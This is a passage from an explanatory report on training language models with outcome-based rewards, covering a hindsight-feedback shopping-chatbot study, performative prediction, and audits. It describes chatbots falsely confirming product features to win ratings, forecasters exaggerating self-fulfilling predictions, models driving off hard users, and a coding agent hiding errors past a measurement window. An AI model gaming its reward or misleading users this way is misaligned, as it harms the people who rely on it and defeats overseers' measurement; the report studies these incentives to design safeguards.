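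The main experiment was a shopping task. A simulated customer had to choose among three products and needed one particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see a table of eight features for each product, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer could not see the table and had to ask. The customer then bought one of the products or none, and the outcome had a utility:

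- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among the suitable products, divided by the price the customer paid.

If the two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. The customer's choice follows the same rule as a model's choice to answer. For the cheaper television, λ is 1, so buying is worthwhile if it is more than 50% likely to be suitable. For the other, λ is 1/0.77, or 1.3, and the threshold is about 56%. The researchers set these penalties, so the task tests whether training makes the chatbot more truthful but can't measure how much a bad purchase would hurt a particular customer.

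A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and compared the service of two shops at a time. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons to train chatbots with DPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that learns from a reward model. One set of chatbots learned from feedback given right after the conversation, and the other from "partial hindsight" feedback, which the customer gave after finding out whether the purchased product had the required feature.

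The results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1, were:

| Training | Average satisfaction | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something unsuitable, even though most gave the chatbot the top rating. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

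Some of the improvement came from saying when information was missing. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. The table did not specify whether the $953 model could. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said it could, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight said the feature was not specified and recommended a suitable television for $1,475.

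### What happened with real participants

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use the two kinds of chatbot, both based on Llama-3-8B, in ten shopping scenarios. The participants asked about features and prices, received prepared replies and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

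| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have considered the two chatbots equally good. Those ratings correlated significantly with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback, so making a chatbot more truthful may also make its first ratings more informative.

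The experiment used real participants but fictional televisions, so nobody lost money on an unsuitable one. The chatbot's replies were prepared in advance, so participants could not question it freely. The experiment is good evidence that information about an outcome changes ratings, but weaker evidence about how strongly people would react to a loss of their own.

Training with hindsight also raised accuracy on the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a collection of trustworthiness benchmarks. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before the shopping training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. The team did not measure calibration or how often the models abstained on ordinary questions.

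### Why the simulator must not believe the chatbot

Suppose a television's listing does not specify its resolution, and 20% of such televisions have 8K. A suitable purchase scores 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot says that the resolution is not specified, the customer leaves without buying, for a score of 0. If it falsely says that the listing confirms 8K, the customer becomes 95% sure and buys. The reward for the false statement depends on where the outcome comes from:

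| Source of the reward | Assumed chance of 8K | Average reward for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's expectation | 95% | +0.9 |
| Real outcomes | 20% | −0.6 |
| Independent simulator, somewhat wrong | 40% | −0.2 |
| Independent simulator, badly wrong | 60% | +0.2 |
| Simulator that reads and partly believes the statement | 70% | +0.4 |

The false statement scores better than the honest one under immediate feedback, but the honest one scores better when ratings are based on real outcomes. It also scores better with a simulator that makes moderate errors, as long as the chatbot's words cannot change the simulator's estimate. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that the method can work without an accurate simulator, and they suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

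They tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B. With PPO, average utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 with immediate feedback. That supports their argument for this task, where a fixed list of features determined whether a purchase was suitable. On a medical question, the simulator would have to predict what a drug does. If it also treated an unsafe dose as safe, as the chatbot did, the simulated patient would recover and training would reinforce the error.

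The fourth row shows another limit. An independent simulator removes the chatbot's incentive to influence the predicted outcome, but the chatbot still gains by steering the customer toward whatever the simulator wrongly favors, for example by making a false statement. The evaluator also considers both the conversation and the outcome, so a persuasive reply may still earn some undeserved credit. If a developer used the chatbot itself as the simulator and kept updating both, training could also change the simulated outcomes through their shared weights.

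The simulation must also extend far enough into the future. A simulated week would miss most of the harm from a contract error that surfaces in a dispute years later. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping the simulation after N steps can misstate the difference in value between two policies by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ), if the reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. With γ at 0.9, the maximum error is 9 when N is 0, 1.1 when N is 20, and 0.05 when N is 50.

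### What hindsight leaves hidden

Partial hindsight corrects only false statements whose results the customer sees. In another conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 one was suitable, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so the outcome did not reveal the cheaper option, although the utility was only 0.81 (770/950). Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle hindsight", which gives the evaluator the full information and would expose this kind of omission.

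In the study with real participants, customers who did not buy anything learned nothing further. If a chatbot wrongly said that no television had 8K, the customer could still be satisfied despite leaving with a utility of 0 instead of up to 1. The feedback is again one-sided, because partial hindsight corrects bad recommendations but not unnecessary warnings.

Real products already provide some evidence of what happens after an answer. Cursor tracks whether edits remain in users' code, and Stoianov and colleagues counted customers who contacted support again, but neither asked people how the outcome affected them. A developer could send users a short question some days after an answer or an abstention, once they have had time to act on it. A tenant who was annoyed by "I don't know", then paid a lawyer $200 and kept the apartment, might rate that reply much higher a month later. Such ratings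 would help estimate λ, which the low satisfaction scores for refusals misrepresent. The developer would still have to correct for people who don't respond and wait for the consequences to occur.

### Scoring a text by its readers' forecasts

Another approach scores a text by how well people predict after reading it, rather than by how satisfied they are. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if its texts let readers make calibrated forecasts. They first train the model to include confidence statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". They then score the reader's forecast with a proper scoring rule and use that score as the training objective.

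Suppose a model's claim that a tax form is due in April has a 70% chance of being right. The table gives the expected Brier score for three ways of expressing it:

| What the text says | Reader's forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The form is certainly due in April | 99% | 0.29 |
| There is a 70% chance that it is due in April | 70% | 0.21 |
| I don't know whether it is due in April | 50% | 0.25 |

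False certainty scores worst. "I don't know" scores better but leaves out useful information. Flattery doesn't raise the score unless it improves the forecast. A reader with a λ of 1 can act on a 70% chance, while a reader with a λ of 3 should check the date first. The text gives the probability p, and each reader applies their own λ, whereas in the shopping task the reward used the same λ for every customer.

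Scoring the forecast requires an outcome, from an answer key or a later event, but nobody has to suffer the consequences of a bad decision. The result also depends on how readers interpret words and numbers. If they treated a stated 70% as 85%, training would favor a lower stated figure, and someone who took that figure literally would be too doubtful. For readers who trust the AI regardless of its stated confidence, only a change in the answer itself would improve the forecast.

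Jiang, Liu and Van Durme point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) that hedged text is often hard to use in later tasks. Their method makes answers less specific so that they are more likely to be true. For example, a model unsure of a form's exact due date could say that it is due in spring, which still tells the reader roughly when to look up the date.

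## Outcomes that the model can influence

A reward based on real outcomes is harder to exploit than one based on ratings, but a model can still raise its reward without becoming more reliable. It can change the event that determines its score, change who asks the questions, or make errors that are discovered only after the measurement period ends.

People who bet on events already have the first of these incentives. In April 2026, a weather sensor at a Paris airport twice recorded sudden spikes to 22°C. According to KEYT, one user of the betting site Polymarket won $14,000 on the first spike and another won $20,000 on the second. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that police were investigating possible tampering, though nobody has confirmed the cause. A model that only writes forecasts can't physically interfere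 with a sensor, but it could still affect outcomes because people read forecasts and act on them.

### Stable forecasts can still be harmful

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper writes D(θ) for the data that arise when a model with settings θ is in use, and defines three terms:

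- **Performative risk** is the model's average loss on D(θ), the data that its own use produces.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model has a lower performative risk.
- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run becomes

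p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is honest here if it equals the chance of a run after publication. Three forecasts meet that standard: 10%, 60% and 90%.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is 100%, even though it is wrong by 5.4 percentage points and nearly guarantees the run. Even a forecaster limited to honest forecasts would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, because both score 0.090. The 90% forecast is perfectly calibrated and stable, but the bank fails nine times out of ten.

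If the newspaper retrains its model after each round, each new forecast equals the chance that the last one produced. The forecasts fall toward 10% if the first one is 55% and rise toward 90% if it is 65%. The first forecast therefore determines whether the bank is likely to survive, and the calibration record looks equally good in both cases.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the model's influence on the data is small enough and the loss function is smooth and curved enough. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds converges to stability, however the model influences the data. An algorithm with low regret can therefore still make a self-fulfilling forecast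 of 90%.

When the model strongly influences the outcome, its predictions may never settle under ordinary retraining. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives videos with high predictions more prominence. Suppose a video's quality alone would earn two minutes of viewing, and each predicted minute adds 1.2 more. Repeated retraining then raises the prediction without limit. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on large predictions makes them settle in proportion to quality. With a penalty weight of 2.4, the prediction settles at 2/(1 + 2.4 − 1.2), or 0.91 minutes, while people actually watch for 3.09. Predictions proportional to quality are good enough for ranking videos, but a model that decides whether to abstain also needs the right probability.

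### When an honest forecast doesn't score best

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast can't affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper rule, a dishonest forecast can score better than the only honest one. This can happen even when the forecast only weakly affects the event.

For example, let the chance of an event be 50% plus a fifth of the forecast. The only honest forecast is 62.5%, with an expected Brier score of 0.2344. A forecast of 66.7% raises the chance to 63.3% and lowers the expected score to 0.2333. The forecaster gains by exaggerating because the higher forecast makes the event slightly more predictable. This gain is so small that it might be lost in the noise of training, but the gain in the bank example is much larger.

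The possible error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. Let L be the largest change in the event's chance, in percentage points, for each point of change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound becomes

error of the best-scoring forecast ≤ L × (its distance from 50%)

In the example, L is 0.2 and the forecast is 16.7 points from 50%, so the limit is 3.3 points, which is exactly the error. A developer who knows that L is at most 0.2 can rule out errors above ten points.

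For yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows a limit on L can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired, but the rule creates very uneven incentives. If L is 1 and the developer wants an error below about 0.7 points, the rule penalizes a small misreport near 67% about 130,000 times as much as one near 50%. A model trained on that score might learn very little about probabilities near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

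A model learns to exploit its influence only if training rewards that. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training can lead to honest forecasts if it treats the event's probability as fixed while adjusting the forecast. Training on past events meets that condition, since the model cannot change them. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents with reinforcement learning, explicitly assumes this in its proof that the score rewards honest forecasts. In live training, a developer could sample several forecasts for each event, publish one and train only on the others. The unpublished forecasts can't earn reward by changing the event, though the model could still settle on the 90% forecast.

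### Changing who asks

A model can also improve its score by losing the users whose questions are difficult for it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change their own future data. In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes easier to predict in the next round.

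Learners did not use this opportunity under ordinary training. They did when the team added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had made their own future easier survived, even though each was trained to reduce only its current error.

In a simulated news recommender, the same method raised accuracy faster but also changed the users faster. Users with little interest in the top article came back less often, and after a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually remained. The team designed the simulation to produce such shifts, so it can't show how common they are in practice. But developers who repeatedly keep the version with the best live results could unintentionally select for the same behavior.

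The usual measures can hide such a loss. Suppose an assistant answers 500 cooking questions with 95% accuracy and 500 tax questions with 60% accuracy. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 22.5%. If half of the tax users leave after bad advice, selective risk falls to 16.7%, although the assistant has not improved. If the assistant instead abstains on every tax question and half of the tax users leave, its coverage rises from 50% to 67%. A developer can detect this by following a fixed group of users, including those who leave. The users whom errors harm most may leave first, which removes evidence about λ, the penalty for an error.

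*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related worst case, in which existing users act as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. Results from existing users would then be misleading about everyone else.

For language models, the evidence covers only parts of this process. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the platform OpenRouter, suggests that the users who stay with a model are those whose work it fits. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that users' requests change considerably over time, which affects models trained on earlier requests. New users or changing habits could explain the shift. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) trains chat models partly on predictions of how users will behave, which could reward the models for changing their users. None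 of these results shows that a language model learned to change its users in order to score better.

### Errors that surface after the measuring period

A reward with a deadline favors errors that surface after it. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for an answer that draws no complaint during the measuring period and subtracts λ points for an error that surfaces in time. If F is the share of errors that surface in time, answering has a higher average reward than abstaining when p is above

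1 − 1/((1 + λ)F)

or always, if that number is negative. When F is 1, this is the correct threshold, λ/(1 + λ). The table uses a λ of 9, a measuring period of seven days and exponential delays.

| Average delay before an error surfaces | Share surfacing within 7 days | Average reward for a wrong answer | Answer threshold the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.9% | −8.99 | 90% |
| 30 days | 21% | −1.08 | 52% |
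| 1 year | 1.9% | +0.81 | 0% |

A wrong answer that goes unnoticed for a year therefore earns almost as much reward as a right one. For example, a coding agent might write a program that sometimes fails to read a price. If the program crashes when this happens, the user complains the same day. If it replaces the missing price with zero, the error may stay hidden until someone checks the annual accounts, so training would favor this version.

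A longer measuring period helps, but when errors have an average delay of one year, the developer would have to wait about 400 days to raise the learned threshold to 85%.

Short periods also make the outcome easier to manipulate. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) looks for signs of manipulation in Bitcoin trading around the close of five-minute Polymarket contracts, which pay $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of the window than at the start. The price moves little on its own in such a short time, so a push of a given size is more likely to decide the result. A trading agent that earned its reward from such contracts would also have an incentive to push the price.

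### Safeguards and their costs

Hiding the model's output from whoever judges the outcome keeps a persuasive answer from swaying the judge. The separate resolver in *Future-as-Label* can work this way. But the judge then can't tell whether the user followed the advice, and if a forecast caused a bank run, the judge would still correctly record that the run happened.

A different AI model is a less independent judge than it might seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. If their errors are as similar when they judge outcomes, a second company's model will often miss the same mistakes.

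A developer can remove the incentive to change the event by withholding randomly chosen forecasts from everyone they could affect and training only on those cases. Suppose a bank run has a 5% chance of happening when the newspaper publishes no forecast. A forecast of 100% would then have an expected Brier score of 0.95, so the model would learn to forecast 5%. But publishing that forecast would raise the chance to 8.5%, so readers would see a forecast that is slightly too low.

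When a developer withholds a forecast, depositors get no warning and could lose money that the forecast would have saved. A leak of the withheld forecasts would also spoil the comparison. If the developer withholds 5% of 1,000 forecasts and 10% of those 50 events happen, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, which is too wide to detect a modest influence. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) studies how to use intervention tests to detect a model's influence on outcomes.

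Another option is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of a COVID-19 forecast. If any forecast above 50% leads to social distancing that prevents an outbreak, and any lower forecast is followed by an outbreak, no single forecast can be right. Separate forecasts for what happens with and without distancing can both be right, provided that forecasting affects the outbreak only through the decision whether to distance.

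However, conditional forecasts create a new way for a model to improve its score with false forecasts, because only the chosen option produces an outcome. Suppose supplier A delivers on time 60% of the time and supplier B 5% of the time. If the model reports both figures accurately, the company chooses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.24. If the model instead forecasts a 1% chance for A, the company chooses B, the expected score improves to 0.0475, and the false forecast for A is never tested.

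Occasionally choosing a supplier at random would expose the lie, but the company would sometimes have to use the worse supplier. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, which requires more than one forecaster. Boeken and colleagues show that a developer can also reward the forecaster for the value of the resulting decision and add a suitably scaled proper score. The developer then has to know how much a late delivery costs the company, and this information about λ is usually missing.

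Following a random sample of answers for a long time catches errors that surface late. It also shows how long errors take to surface, which the developer needs to know to correct early results. If a developer follows 200 of 10,000 answers for a year and finds that 10% were wrong, the margin of error is about four percentage points. By then the developer may have replaced the model many times, and a newer model's errors may take longer to surface, so the developer has to keep starting new samples.

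Early signals can't simply replace this follow-up. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looked for early signs that users of a recommendation service would keep returning. Several shallow signals changed from positive to negative, or the reverse, once the analysis accounted for how much content users had seen.

An independent audit of a random sample avoids the wait. The auditor should choose the sample after the model has answered, so that neither the model nor the developer can prepare for it. If experts check 2% of answers and the developer trains only on those, the measuring period no longer matters. The formula for the learned threshold still applies, but F is now the share of errors that the experts catch. With λ at 9, the model learns a threshold of 87.5% if they catch 80% of errors and 80% if they catch half. The main drawback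 is again the time the experts must spend.

If we can't tell from the audit whether some answers are right, a range for their accuracy is still useful. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* retrains the model on a loss that assumes the worst case where outcomes are unknown. In simulated lending, the results were close to those from training with every outcome known.

Audits alone may not remove the incentive to influence events. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) includes audits in a model of forecasting and finds that strictly proper scores still don't deter manipulation, though a simple class of other scoring rules does remove the incentive. An auditor who only compared forecasts with events would approve the newspaper's 90% forecast, because the bank would fail nine times out of ten. To find the harm, the auditor would need to compare the bank with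 similar banks about which the newspaper had published nothing.
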